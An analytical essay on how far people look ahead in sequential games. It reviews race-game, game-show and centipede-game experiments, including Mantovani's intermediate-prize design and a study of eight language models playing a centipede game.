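Rampal's game with nine items fits the same general solution, because a player who must avoid taking the last item is racing to take the eighth. The losing positions have 9, 5 or 1 items left. A player with 7 left who removes 3 makes a mistake, because the opponent can then take 3 and leave only the last one. In both of his experiments, players made fewer mistakes as the number of items fell, and he considers this strong evidence of limited foresight. The game is too short to show much about how limited that foresight is, because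 a player who can see four plies ahead, including the opponent's forced removal of the last item, plays it perfectly.

### Chess players and round numbers

Chess players regularly think several moves ahead, so they might be expected to do well in the race game. Levitt and colleagues recruited 206 chess players, including 26 grandmasters and 20 international masters, at two American tournaments in 2008. Each pair played two races to 100 in random order for a prize of $10, one with additions of 1 to 9 and the other with additions of 1 to 10.

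In the 1–9 version, the losing positions are the multiples of 10 from 10 to 90, and the second player can force a win. Nearly 60% of the chess players found the solution. In the 1–10 version, the losing positions run from 1, 12 and 23 up to 89, as in the textbook's race to 100, and the first player can force a win. Changing the range from 1–9 to 1–10 affected play considerably.

The two versions are equally deep. The winning player's first move brings the total to 10 in one version and 1 in the other, which in both cases is the ninth losing position before the target. Seeing that this move wins requires looking 19 plies ahead. Levitt and colleagues describe this as reasoning back ten moves because they count only the player's own. If players had a fixed planning horizon, they should perform equally well in both versions. Mantovani points out that 10, 20, 30 is an easier sequence to notice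 than 1, 12, 23. Someone who spots the multiples of 10 can play perfectly without looking ahead, by always bringing the total to the next one.

Levitt and colleagues acknowledge that their game is not strictly a test of backward induction. Players have to work back through their own winning totals but never have to decide what the opponent's best move would be, because they can counter any reply. This limitation comes from the game's dominant strategy, which makes beliefs about the opponent unnecessary but also lets a player solve the game with a short rule.

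Performance in the races was strongly related to a player's chess ranking, according to Mantovani's summary of the study. But strong players can be good at noticing number patterns as well as at searching ahead, so we can't tell from this correlation which ability the races measured. Comparing 1–9 with 1–10 is more useful because the pattern is easier to see in one than in the other, while the number of plies stays the same. A test of lookahead should use the version without round numbers and vary the target and range between games. Tutić and Grehl similarly gave every game its own settings, to study people's initial responses with as little chance to learn as possible.

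### Evidence from a television show

Students playing the race game for $20 may not try very hard. The American game show *The Price Is Right* offers a much larger prize in a sequential game with simple rules, and Klein Teeselink and colleagues collected data on 10,071 plays of that game, going back to 1979.

Three contestants take turns at a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 from 5 to 100. After one spin, a contestant either stops or spins again and adds the two results. The contestant with the highest score that does not exceed 100 goes to the final, where the prizes are worth tens of thousands of dollars on average. Everyone knows the earlier scores, and the wheel is the only source of chance.

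The correct decision depends on how many rivals are still to come. The first contestant has two rivals to beat and should normally spin again with anything below 70. A contestant who is ahead with only one rival left should stop at 55 or 60, depending on the value of the prizes. A first contestant who has spun 65 and thinks only about the next person will therefore stop when they should spin again.

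In the data, first contestants made more mistakes than second contestants, and almost all of their mistakes were stopping when they should have spun. Second contestants spun when they should have stopped almost as often as they made the opposite mistake. Limited foresight predicts this difference. Only one person follows the second contestant, so for the second contestant, looking one contestant ahead is the same as looking to the end of the game.

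An earlier study by Tenorio and Cason (2002) attributed the early stopping to omission bias, a tendency to prefer losing by doing nothing to losing by acting. Contestants who spin again and go over 100 eliminate themselves, whereas those who stop can only lose to someone else. Klein Teeselink and colleagues had many more informative decisions by second contestants, who also risk eliminating themselves, than Tenorio and Cason did. When they added omission bias to a model with random errors, the model described the first contestants better but the second contestants worse. When they allowed some contestants to treat the next player as the last, the model described both well.

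They estimate that about 41% of contestants looked only one contestant ahead. The share fell from 65% in the earliest of four periods to 18% in the latest, so people seem to have learned from four decades of watching others play. These percentages depend on the model, and they come from contestants who were chosen by producers and had to decide in front of a studio audience. Still, short lookahead clearly persisted despite high stakes. The model fit best when it included random errors, so a researcher who attributes every wrong move to a short horizon will underestimate how far people look ahead.

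### Where the plain race leaves two explanations

Across these experiments, people play poorly when the end is far away and well when it is near. Limited backward induction could explain this, but so could payoff-sensitive errors, which are more common when they reduce a player's expected payoff less. If both players move at random for the rest of the race to 21, leaving the opponent on 17 instead of 16 raises a player's chance of winning from 44% to 67%, while leaving 13 instead of 12 raises it only from 51% to 54%. If players expect many mistakes on both sides, an early error therefore barely lowers their chance of winning, and agent quantal response equilibrium predicts more errors early in the game. However, players in Gneezy and colleagues' data made no errors on the last move, which counts against this explanation.

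Short lookahead is harder to distinguish from reasoning that starts at the end and stops too soon. Suppose one player in the race to 66 looks five plies ahead from the current total, while another works backward from 66, finds that 59 and 52 are losing positions for whoever must move, and stops there. At 20, neither can find a winning move. At 48, the first finds a win by searching forward and the second remembers that 52 is a losing position for the opponent, so both add 4. They make the same correct moves from there to the end. More games between them would not reveal which method each player uses, because both methods predict the same moves at every total.

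Learning does not settle the matter either, because both players start to play correctly from earlier totals as the first player's horizon grows and the second player's chain of losing positions lengthens. In both cases, the errors would disappear in the order that Gneezy and colleagues observed. The remarks of people who spoke aloud support the account of reasoning from the end, at least once they had reached 11 and seen that it loses. But they began by searching forward, and they kept retracing the remaining moves after they knew the answer.

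The distinction matters for predicting what a player will do elsewhere. A player who looks five plies ahead will notice any important consequence within that range at any point in the game, while one who has worked out only the last five plies may miss an opportunity in the middle. The plain race has no such opportunity, so Mantovani added a small prize partway through.

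## Adding an intermediate prize to separate short lookahead from equilibrium play

Mantovani's modified race keeps the start at 1, the additions of 1 to 6, and the main prize of 100 points for whoever reaches 66. It adds an intermediate prize of 30 points for whoever brings the total to exactly 40. Play continues after that, so one player can win both prizes or each can win one. A player who looks only a few plies ahead will notice the small prize long before they see how to win the large one.

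### Two sets of losing positions

Each prize has its own losing positions, which are 7 apart, counting back from the total that wins it.

| Prize | Losing positions |
| --- | --- |
| 100 points at 66 | 3, 10, 17, 24, 31, 38, 45, 52, 59 |
| 30 points at 40 | 5, 12, 19, 26, 33 |

The two lists have no number in common, so no single move can secure both prizes. Anyone who takes the 30 points leaves the opponent at 40, and the opponent can then add 5 to reach 45 and secure the 100 points.

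From 1, the first player can move to 3 and secure the large prize, or to 5 and secure the small one. In equilibrium the first player moves to 3, and the second player then takes the small prize. The totals run 3, 5, 10, 12, 17, 19 and so on, with the first player adding 5 each turn after the opening and the second adding 2, until the second player reaches 40 and the first moves to 45.

The small prize would be useless for this test at 38 or 45, because those totals are on the winning path to 66. A player who looked ahead only as far as the small prize would follow that path by accident.

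### The choice at 30

Suppose the total is 30. Adding 3 leaves 33 and secures the small prize. Seeing this takes 3 plies: the move to 33, the opponent's reply and the move to 40. Adding 1 leaves 31 and secures the large prize, but seeing this takes 11 plies. A player with a horizon of 3 to 9 plies sees that adding 3 guarantees 30 points, while the race for the 100 points looks undecided whatever they do, so they add 3. A player with a horizon of 11 or more sees that the choice is between 30 points and 100, and adds 1.

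A player with a horizon of exactly 10 plies can see that the opponent wins the large prize after a move to 33, but not who wins it after a move to 31. This player will add 1 if they value the undecided race at more than 30 points. The midpoint rule values it at 50, so a player using that rule will add 1. A player with a horizon of 2 would avoid 34, 35 and 36, because the opponent could then reach 40 in one move, but would have no reason to prefer any of the other three moves.

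The same choice comes up at other totals.

| Total | Move that secures the small prize | Plies needed to see it | Move that secures the large prize | Plies needed to see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 | to 40 | 1 | to 38 | 9 |
| 30 | to 33 | 3 | to 31 | 11 |
| 23 | to 26 | 5 | to 24 | 13 |
| 16 | to 19 | 7 | to 17 | 15 |
| 9 | to 12 | 9 | to 10 | 17 |
| 2 | to 5 | 11 | to 3 | 19 |

In every row, the player adds 3 for the small prize and 1 for the large one, so someone who always adds 3 would look short-sighted. Testing other totals can reveal that habit. At 28, adding 3 leads to 31 and the large prize, while adding 5 leads to 33 and the small one.

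This design also reduces a problem with the plain race, where a player who values positions by imagining random play can find the right move without looking far ahead. From 30, a player can move to 31 or 33, and random play from either gives both sides a very nearly even chance of reaching 66. The difference is worth less than a point, so it can't outweigh a guaranteed 30 points. The same estimates could still lead a player who looks only one ply ahead to choose 33, because random play from there gives them their best chance of landing on 40. The test is therefore better at distinguishing 3 plies of lookahead from 11 than 1 from 3.

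### A player who wants both prizes

Moving to 33 doesn't prove that a player is short-sighted. A player at 30 who has worked out the whole game may also move there if they think the opponent hasn't. They can take the 30 points at 40 and, if the opponent then misses 45, return to the winning path and take the 100 points as well. Mantovani calls this player "confident".

Rampal's practised players took the same kind of gamble in his 13-item experiment. Before each game against a person, both players faced a perfect computer, and the 48 practised players saw how their opponent had done. They were more likely to ask to move first, a losing position against perfect play, if the opponent had lost to the computer. When the opponent's mistake then gave them a chance to win, they took it 24 times out of 27.

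Mantovani uses claims to tell confident players from short-sighted ones. A claim is a player's prediction that they will win a given prize. Players may claim either prize or both at any time, including during the opponent's turn, but they can't withdraw a claim. A correct claim earns one point for each step between the current total and the prize, so early claims earn more. A wrong claim incurs a fine. The opponent never learns of the claim, so a player can't use it to bluff.

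His description of the design gives the fine as 15 points, but it is 20 in the printed instructions. The students presumably based their decisions on the printed figure. From 30, a player who sees the whole game can choose among three plans. The table assumes that an opponent who misses 45 adds 1, which is the best case for the middle plan.

| Plan at 30 | Points if the opponent misses 45 | Points if the opponent finds 45 |
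| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim for the large prize and claim it | 136 | 136 |
| Aim for both, claim only the small prize now | 165 | 40 |
| Aim for both and claim both now | 176 | 25 with a fine of 15, 20 with a fine of 20 |

Let *q* be the probability that the opponent misses 45. The middle plan is worth 40 + 125*q* on average, so it beats the first only if *q* is above 0.768. With a fine of 15, claiming both prizes is worth 25 + 151*q*, so the middle plan beats it only if *q* is below 0.577. No probability meets both conditions, so a player confident enough to go for both prizes should also claim both. Someone who moves to 33 and claims only the small prize has probably not seen how to win the large one.

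The general condition for claiming only the small prize is

96 / (126 − *a*) < *q* < *f* / (40 − *t* + *a* + *f*),

where *t* is the current total, *f* is the fine and *a* is what the opponent adds at 40. With a fine of 20, the upper limit at 30 rises from 0.577 to 0.645, which is still too low. The limits first cross at 37 with a fine of 15 and at 35 with a fine of 20, and the possible range at 35 is only 0.768 to 0.769. From either total the player can take the small prize immediately. For players who care only about their average payoff, the discrepancy over the fine is therefore harmless.

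It matters more for cautious players. Economists often measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payoff and 0.5 for someone who values a payoff by its square root. Mantovani shows that below 0.5 the argument holds for any player who can't reach 40 in one move, and he notes that most studies put the average person below his limits. But he used the smaller fine, and the limit is lower with the larger one. At 30, the argument fails above about 0.86 with a fine of 15 and above about 0.52 with a fine of 20. Some students were probably that cautious, but the argument would fail for them only if they also held a very particular belief about the opponent. With a coefficient of 0.7 and a fine of 20, *q* would have to be between 0.84 and 0.86.

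Claims also help with the level-k model. A level-1 player expects a random opponent, who has at most a 1 in 216 chance of hitting 45, 52 and 59 in succession from 40. Level-1 players should therefore go for both prizes and claim both at once.

| Player at 30 | Move | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon of 3 to 9 plies | to 33 | small prize only |
| Sees the whole game, expects good play | to 31 | large prize |
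| Sees the whole game, expects a mistake | to 33 | both |
| Level-1 | to 33 | both |
| Level-2 or higher | to 31, unless earlier mistakes suggest a random opponent | large prize, or both against a random opponent |
| Works back from 66 and stops after a few steps | any | none yet |

### What the students did

Mantovani ran the experiment at the University of Milan-Bicocca on 15 June 2012. Of the 96 undergraduates who took part, 48 played the plain race and 48 played the version with the small prize. Both groups could make claims and played eight games without a time limit, alternating between moving first and second. Mantovani paid them for one randomly chosen game, at 10 points to the euro. He paid both prizes at the end of the session, so impatience can't explain why someone took the small one.

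In the first four games, students who could move to 5 failed to do so more than 90% of the time, slightly worse than the 83% expected from guessing. Their error rate for the small prize fell to 45% once they could move to 33, a move they made about three times as often as chance would predict. When they could move to 31, at nearly the same totals, their error rate for the large prize was still about 80%, which is close to chance.

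This comparison is the experiment's strongest evidence for short lookahead. Students who reasoned from 66 and stopped early would have had no reason to head for 33, and students who saw the whole game and expected good play would have moved to 31. Errors on the large prize fell sharply only after the stretch in which players could move to 45.

Experience helped much less in this version than in the plain race. In the last four games, students made fewer errors on the small prize, but their error rate for the large prize was unchanged until they had passed the chance to move to 45. Over the eight games of the plain race, the average position of a player's last error moved from beyond the stretch leading to 38 to before the stretch leading to 24.

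Some of these supposed errors may have been good decisions. If opponents missed 45 about 80% of the time, as the overall error rate suggests, a player at 30 who had reasoned through the whole game could expect 136 points from going for the large prize alone and about 145 from going for both and claiming both. At least one student won both prizes in the game that counted for payment, because the highest payment was €25.40, and the large prize with the earliest possible claim would have brought only €20.50, including the €4 endowment.

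To allow for such players, Mantovani looked for students who claimed both prizes, won the small one and made no later error on the large one. He treated their earlier moves away from the path to 66 as deliberate, which reduced the difference between the two versions. Before the adjustment, a rank-sum test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than in the other, gave a *p*-value that rounded to zero for the difference in last errors. After the adjustment, the *p*-value was 0.06.

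Even these *p*-values are too low. Another of his tests measures the largest gap between the two distributions of last errors, which is 0.2188. That is 84/384 to four decimal places, and 384 is 48 students times eight games. The test evidently treats each student's eight games as unrelated, although a student who solves the race in one game will probably play well in the next. The pattern may well be real, but the evidence that the small prize causes more errors is weaker than the *p*-values suggest.

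Mantovani also points out that most students made their last error on the small prize before their last error on the large one. This order is not very informative, because even a random player would usually show it. Nobody can make an error on the small prize once the total has passed 40, while errors on the large prize remain possible for another 20 steps or more. Comparing the two kinds of error at similar totals, as above, avoids this problem.

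### Claims and decision times

Students claimed the large prize about 65% of the time in the plain race. When there was also a small prize, they claimed the large one 67% of the time and the small one 60% of the time. The fine applied to 29% of claims on each prize. If these percentages count each player in each game, more than 90% of large prizes went to someone who had claimed them, since only one of the two players can win.

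Students made their large-prize claims either almost immediately or only at the last few losing positions before 66. Many claimed before they had stopped making errors, so an early claim could be a bet on outplaying the opponent rather than a sign of having solved the game. But almost everyone who made a claim within three losing positions of a prize played without error from then on.

Students tended to claim the small prize earlier than the large one, as short lookahead predicts. But the same timing problem arises, because a player has to claim the small prize before the total reaches 40. Mantovani's argument is about how students who moved towards 40 and claimed only the small prize compare with those who claimed both at the same time, but he doesn't give separate numbers for these groups. In the abstract of a 2015 working paper, he reports that a few players tried to exploit their opponents'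 limited foresight, while most thought strategically only about nearby positions.

The time students took to move gives some independent evidence of short lookahead. In the plain race, they took about 10 seconds per move until the total reached 40. The average then rose to about 30 seconds around 50 and fell back to 10 by 60. With the small prize, a second peak of similar size appeared between 20 and 40. Students seem to have thought hardest as each prize came within reach. A player who solved the game at the start and then followed a plan would have no reason to slow down twice.

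Students took longest at losing positions. As they gained experience, they moved faster from winning positions but not from losing ones. At the second-to-last losing position before a prize (52 for the large prize, 26 for the small one), they took more than 40 seconds on average. At the last (59 or 33), they were about as quick as at winning positions. Mantovani suggests that players at 52 realized they were in trouble and checked for a way out. This fits a short search, but slow moves don't show that players have only just discovered the answer. They may be rechecking it, as Gneezy and colleagues' players did.

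After the games, Mantovani asked the students how they had played. About 15% described the full set of losing positions, far fewer than the 40% with a perfect record late in the plain race. About half named only some of the last three losing positions, and about a third said they had tried to reach the "hot-spots" near the prizes quickly.

He concludes that most students could reason two, three or four steps ahead. Judging by their last errors in the plain race, most students without a near-perfect record began to move reliably at 45, 52 or 59, which corresponds to 7, 5 or 3 plies. These figures are better treated as rough estimates for this game than as exact limits.

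### A prize on the winning path

Mantovani accepts that the second prize might have caused some of the extra errors simply by giving students more to think about. An experimenter can separate this effect from short lookahead by putting the small prize on the winning path. The game is then just as complicated, but a player who looks only as far as the small prize will also be moving toward the large one.

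Kelly Padden Hall had already run an experiment of this kind at the University of Tennessee. In Hall (2009), *A Pure Test of Backward Induction*, students raced a computer to 21, adding 1 to 3 or, in other versions, 1 to 4 on each turn. Students earned 100 points for winning. In some versions, they could earn another 50 by reaching an earlier total, either on or off the winning path. The analysis covers 179 students, who each played 30 rounds of one version.

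The student always moved first and could force a win. The computer played at random while the student stayed on the winning path, except that it took the small prize whenever it could. If the student left the path, the computer played perfectly for the rest of the round. A student therefore had to make every move correctly to win, which a student moving at random would do in about 0.4% of rounds.

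| Small prize | Change in the chance of winning, compared with no small prize |
| --- | --- |
| On the path, near the middle | +34 percentage points |
| On the path, early | +18 percentage points |
| Off the path, early | +0.2 percentage points |
| Off the path, near the middle | −8 percentage points |

Students won 25% of rounds without a small second prize. Adding one on the winning path raised the win rate a great deal, while adding one off the path near the middle lowered it somewhat. Short lookahead predicts both effects. If complexity were the main problem, a second prize should have lowered the win rate wherever it was. The results would also be hard to explain if students had seen the whole game from the start, because they would then have won every round in every version.

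There is much less evidence for the harmful effect than for the helpful one, and Hall calls for more tests with prizes off the path. One of the existing off-path tests was also poor because students, who could add 1 to 4, could not reach the early prize at all. The experiment had no claims either, although a student who went for both prizes was bound to fail, since the computer never gave back the winning position.

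The helpful effect could also come from learning. A prize on the path rewards a student for being in the right place, even in a round they go on to lose. Once students found a way to reach the on-path prize near the middle, they usually won the whole race in the same round or the next. When the prize near the middle was off the path, they needed at least eight more rounds on average. Hall suggests that the prize divides one long race into two shorter ones that are easier to solve.

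This suggestion raises an explanation that Mantovani's design doesn't fully exclude. A student might work backward from each prize separately and remember 33 and 26 for the small one, and 59 and 52 for the large one. At 30 they would move to 33 and claim only the small prize, just like someone searching a few plies forward. The decision times make it less likely that they worked out both sets of positions at the start, but they could have done each calculation when it became relevant. Mantovani considers a version of this, in which players deal with one problem at a time and think about the large prize only after 40.

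For some purposes the difference doesn't matter, because both players miss a consequence beyond the next prize. But it would matter if someone warned them about 66 before they moved. A player who had only been dealing with one problem at a time might then find 31, while a player who could not search 11 plies ahead would still choose 33.

### How much one experiment can support

The results with claims come from one laboratory and a single day of sessions. Mantovani reported them first in a doctoral thesis and then in the 2015 working paper. Rampal, who independently developed his own modified race, cites the work as demonstrating limited backward induction and notes that it does not focus on differences between players. Later papers that cite Mantovani cover subjects such as network formation and cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Judging by their titles, none appears to replicate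 the race with an intermediate prize and claims.

Klein Teeselink and colleagues found short lookahead among game-show contestants, which makes the main conclusion more plausible. But their data can't show whether a nearby reward draws players away from a better one further on, which we can test by adding the small prize.

Practice also complicates the results, because Mantovani's model is meant for people new to a game, yet his students played eight times and got better at reaching the small prize. A replication could compare only their first games, which would exclude the effect of learning and count each person once. It could also place the small prize at 38 for one group and at 40 for another, let both groups make claims, and record which prizes each player claims when they choose between the two paths.

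## Reading the centipede game without mistaking preferences for lookahead

In the centipede game, unlike a race, both players gain if they keep passing, so someone who sees the whole game may still have good reasons to pass. Mantovani therefore considered it a poor test of backward induction. It is still one of the most popular games in that research, and researchers have started giving it to language models.

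### Where short lookahead leads a player to take

McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move game adds two moves to the four-move version described in the first section, and the piles keep doubling. At move 5 the first player can take 64 coins and leave 16. At move 6 the second player can take 128 and leave 32. If neither player takes, the first player gets 256 and the second gets 64.

A first player who looks two plies ahead can see both remaining moves at move 5. The second player would take at move 6 and leave the first player 32 coins, so the first player takes 64 at move 5. At move 3, the first player can see only as far as the second player's choice at move 4. Taking there would give the second player 32, while the second player's possible payoffs after passing are 16, 128 and 64, which average 69. The first player therefore expects a pass. The first player's own possible payoffs after that pass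 average 117, so they pass at move 3 instead of taking 16 coins.

Each additional ply of foresight moves the end of the game forward by one move.

| Foresight of both players | First player takes at | Second player takes at | Game ends at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 plies | move 5 | move 6 | move 5 |
| 3 plies | move 5 | move 4 | move 4 |
| 4 plies | move 3 | move 4 | move 3 |

The table is the same whether players value the cut-off positions by the midpoint rule or by imagining random play, but it changes completely if they use the worst payoff. A player who looks one ply ahead then takes at move 1, because passing could leave them with 2 coins instead of 4. The equilibrium move can therefore come from a player who hardly looks ahead. Mantovani writes that any valuation meeting his conditions makes passing look better where foresight stops, but his list of acceptable valuations includes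 the worst payoff.

Mantovani describes the distribution of endings in McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move game as bell-shaped. He argues that a foresight of two or three plies, and possibly four for some players, accounts for most people's initial play in standard centipede experiments. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (Levin and Zhang, 2022) gives figures from a later experiment in which students played six-move games with the same doubling payoffs. Of 200 games, 6 ended at move 1, 33 at move 2, 68 at move 3, 60 at move 4, 27 at move 5 and 5 at move 6, and in one game nobody took. About 78% ended at moves 3 to 5, the three moves in the last column of the table.

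### Other reasons to stop at the same moves

Level-k players take at the same moves as players with limited foresight, for k from one to six. In Levin and Zhang's solution, a level-2 player takes at move 5 in the first seat and at move 6 in the second. For level 3 the moves are 5 and 4, and for level 4 they are 3 and 4. But level-k players pass because of their beliefs about the opponent, so we can't tell from a game that ends at move 4 which kind of player ended it.

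A player with full foresight can also end the game this way. If the second player expects the first to take at move 5, the best reply is to take at move 4.

Shared generosity can't produce a bell-shaped distribution by itself, but differences between players can. Suppose both players see the whole game, and each values a coin for the other at some fraction of a coin for themselves. A fraction of 1 means wanting the largest total payout. At move 6 the second player can give up 64 coins so that the first receives 224 more, which is worthwhile if the fraction is above 2/7. If both players are known to be that generous, they pass at every move. If the fraction is below 2/7 for both, the first player takes at move 1. But a selfish second player who knows that the first is generous passes until move 6 and then takes the 128 coins.

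The last move is the easiest to interpret. Nobody moves afterwards, so neither doubts about the opponent nor a short horizon can explain a pass there. An agent that passes either prefers the outcome of passing or has misread the payoffs.

### Two groups of chess players

In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play the game, and 69% of them took at the first move, including every grandmaster. Levitt and colleagues put the figure for McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment at roughly 5%. Palacios-Huerta and Volij then brought chess players and students into the laboratory for ten repetitions of the game. Levitt and colleagues ran their own version with chess players and got a very different result. The table shows how often players took when they reached each move, using figures compiled by Levin and Zhang.

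| First player and second player | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student and student | 3% | 17% | 42% | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Student and chess player | 30% | 52% | 61% | 69% | 100% | not reached |
| Chess player and student | 37.5% | 44% | 56% | 61% | 100% | not reached |
| Chess player and chess player | 72.5% | 64% | 90% | 100% | not reached | not reached |
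| Levitt and colleagues' chess players | 4% | 10% | 19% | 35% | 59% | 63% |

Students who moved first took immediately ten times as often against chess players as against other students. Nothing suggests that the students facing chess players could see further ahead than the others. They may have expected chess players to take early, or learned during the ten games that they do. Palacios-Huerta and Volij attribute the difference to players' rationality and to what they know about the opponent's rationality. Rampal found a similar effect of the opponent's experience in his winner-take-all game, where generosity could not explain it.

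In Levitt and colleagues' version, only 4 of 102 games ended at the first move, although both players knew chess well. Nineteen games reached move 6, and in seven of them the second player passed, giving up half of what they could have taken. These seven players weren't just maximizing their own payoff, but they may not be typical, because a game reaches move 6 only if both players have passed on every earlier move.

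The same people also played the races to 100, which many of them solved. Levitt and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a person's choices in the centipede game and their performance in the races. Rampal reports that the best race players rarely took at any move of the centipede game. Levitt and colleagues conclude that failing to take at the first move has little to do with an inability to reason backward.

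This comparison is good evidence against treating a pass as a sign of short lookahead, at least for people who can solve a much longer race. It is weaker evidence that backward reasoning has no influence on how people play the centipede game. Only four games ended at the first move, so there was little variation at that move for race skill to explain, and some players may have solved the races by noticing a number pattern rather than reasoning backward.

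The race results also don't explain why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Levin and Zhang suggest that the groups had different beliefs about their opponents. In their model, each player starts with a probability that the opponent chooses at random and revises it as the game goes on. Passing just before a sophisticated opponent would take is worthwhile if this probability is above 2/7. The starting probabilities that fit best are 0 for Palacios-Huerta and Volij's pairs of chess players, 0.1 for their mixed pairs, 0.35 for their pairs of students and 0.5 for Levitt and colleagues' players.

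So Levitt and colleagues' chess players may have had less confidence in their opponents. But Levin and Zhang inferred these probabilities from the choices they were trying to explain, and their model predicts that every sophisticated player takes at move 6. A mixture of level-1, level-2 and level-3 players also fits the data better, with an average error of 9 percentage points compared with 13. The dispute is therefore still open, and fitting models to the moves at which players took can't settle it.

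### Changing only how the payoffs are displayed

Crosetto and Mantovani tested whether people take at a different move when the game is harder to think through. In June 2012, 210 people in Jena played a twelve-move version twelve times, with a new partner each time. A player who took at move *r* received 4*r* euros and the other received *r*. If nobody took, the first player received 52 euros and the second 13.

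One group saw the usual game tree with the final payoffs at every ending. A second group read the formula for the payoffs and had to work out future amounts themselves. A third saw a tree showing only how each pass would change each player's earnings. The average game ended at move 3.52 with the full tree, 4.08 with the formula and 4.17 with the changes in earnings. In all three groups, games became shorter with experience.

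The game and the money were identical, so the later endings suggest that players reasoned less far ahead when doing so took more effort. When each repetition was tested separately, to avoid counting the same person several times, the difference between the full tree and the formula was statistically significant in nine of the twelve.

Crosetto and Mantovani expected the third display to encourage reciprocity as well, because it presented each pass as a sacrifice that benefits the other player. Except in the final repetition, games with this display lasted no longer than games with the formula. Crosetto and Mantovani cautiously conclude that cognitive limits affect behaviour in the centipede game more than preferences do. Their caution is justified, because the third display was also the hardest to understand. Players spent an average of 257 seconds on its comprehension questions, compared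 with 148 for the formula and 104 for the full tree.

Cox and James (2012) found the opposite effect. According to Mantovani, they presented a centipede game either as a tree or as an auction in which players had to calculate future payoffs. Players took earlier in the auction than in the tree. Cox and James's game was more competitive, because the player who didn't take got nothing, and it was complicated even as a tree.

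Mantovani's model can accommodate both results. In a fairly simple game, extra difficulty reduces foresight, so players stop reasoning backward from the end but still notice the large payoffs there, and they pass for longer. In a harder game, it may also reduce sight, so players ignore distant payoffs and take the money. This account is plausible, but Crosetto and Mantovani proposed it after seeing the conflict, and the model has no formula for when one effect gives way to the other. Until someone tests that, an earlier ending could mean either more reasoning or less.

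Because the payoffs in Jena grow steadily, the average ending there is also very weak evidence of how far ahead people looked. Suppose two players with the same foresight stop at move 3. Their foresight is one ply if they value the positions where their lookahead stops by imagining random play, four plies if they use the simple average and six if they use the midpoint rule. In the doubling game, all three rules give a foresight of four plies.

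### Eight language models without reasoning

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (October 2026), Saponara, Abels and colleagues gave a six-move centipede game to eight language models. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Mini and GPT-5.4-Nano from OpenAI, Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, Gemma-4-31B from Google, and Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba. The researchers switched reasoning off, so each model answered with a single letter, and used the probabilities it assigned to the two letters to calculate how likely it was to take. The results may not hold for the same models when they can write out their reasoning first.

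The shared sum starts at 40 points and grows by 40 per move. Whoever takes it gets three quarters. If nobody takes it, both players get 0 in one version and 140 in the other. Under backward induction, a selfish player takes at the first move in both versions.

The researchers asked the model to choose at each of the six moves, telling it that everyone had passed until then. This shows what the model would do even at moves it would never reach in its own games. They also tried two kinds of prompt, one asking the model to choose as a participant and the other asking it to predict a participant's choice.

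GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always took on most moves. GPT-5.4 did so from the third move onwards. GPT-5.4-Mini and Llama-3.3-70B took less often on the fourth move, and on the sixth in the version that could end in an equal split. GPT-5.1 always passed in the equal-split version. In the version that could end with nothing, its probability of taking rose sharply only in the second half of the game.

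GPT-5.4-Nano, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3.5-9B each had a success probability below 23% on a six-question test of the rules and payoffs, while most of the models scored above 97%. Yet their choices alone make GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B look like skilled backward reasoners. One question was how many points the second player gets if they pass at move 2 and the first player takes at move 3. The second player needs the answer, 30, to compare with the 60 points they would get by taking at move 2. GPT-5.4-Nano got this question wrong almost every time, so that comparison is probably not why it took at move 2.

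A model can take at every move just by choosing the larger share, without considering how the other player would reply. A preference for one letter is a less likely explanation, because swapping the labels made little difference. Gemma-4-31B took just as reliably and was not among the models that failed the test. It may have reasoned backward, but it would have made the same moves by always choosing the larger share.

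GPT-5.4's choices also have a simple explanation. Suppose that, in the version that can end with nothing, a player looks one ply ahead and values passing at the average of its possible payoffs. At move 2, passing is worth 76 points and taking is worth 60, so the player passes. At move 3, passing is worth 62.5 and taking is worth 90, so the player takes, and would also take at any later move. The midpoint and random-play rules lead to the same choices.

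At the last move of the equal-split version, GPT-5.1 passes, which loses it 40 points and gains the other player 80. That choice needs no lookahead. Saponara and colleagues suggest that the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 might reflect a correction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If they are right, OpenAI changed the move at which its model takes without necessarily changing how far it looks ahead.

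Most of the models played both versions in much the same way, whereas people responded to the ending. A selfish player who reasons backward from the ending also plays both versions identically, so the models' play doesn't show that they overlooked it.

### Giving the models a preference

Saponara and colleagues then told the models how much weight to give the other player's payoff. They used a standard questionnaire in which a person chooses six times between ways of dividing points with someone else. The answers give an angle, which is 0 degrees for someone who ignores the other person's payoff and higher for someone who gives it more weight. The researchers put real participants' answers and the resulting angle in the prompt and instructed the model to act accordingly.

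The table gives the probability of taking, estimated from curves that the researchers fitted to the combined choices of all eight models. An angle of 37 degrees was one of the most common among the human participants.

| Move | Nothing at the end, 0 degrees | Nothing at the end, 37 degrees | Equal split at the end, 0 degrees | Equal split at the end, 37 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 14% | 31% | 12% |
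| 2 | 61% | 36% | 60% | 24% |
| 3 | 79% | 50% | 78% | 35% |
| 4 | 66% | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| 5 | 87% | 76% | 81% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 59% | 33% |

At move 3 of the equal-split version, the one-sentence instruction about generosity reduced the probability of taking from 78% to 35%. An evaluator who treated passing as a sign of short lookahead would wrongly conclude that the instruction had made the models look fewer moves ahead.

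The exception at move 6 makes sense because passing there leaves both players with nothing. The models apparently took some account of consequences at least one ply ahead, rather than passing more whenever a prompt sounded generous.

Saponara and colleagues' results suggest that measuring a model's own preferences with the questionnaire won't let us correct its centipede results for them. Without instructions, the models' answers depended on whether the prompt asked them to choose or to predict someone else's choice, and on the order of the options. On average, the researchers found no relation between a model's answers and its uninstructed play in the centipede game.

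### How to use the game to measure lookahead

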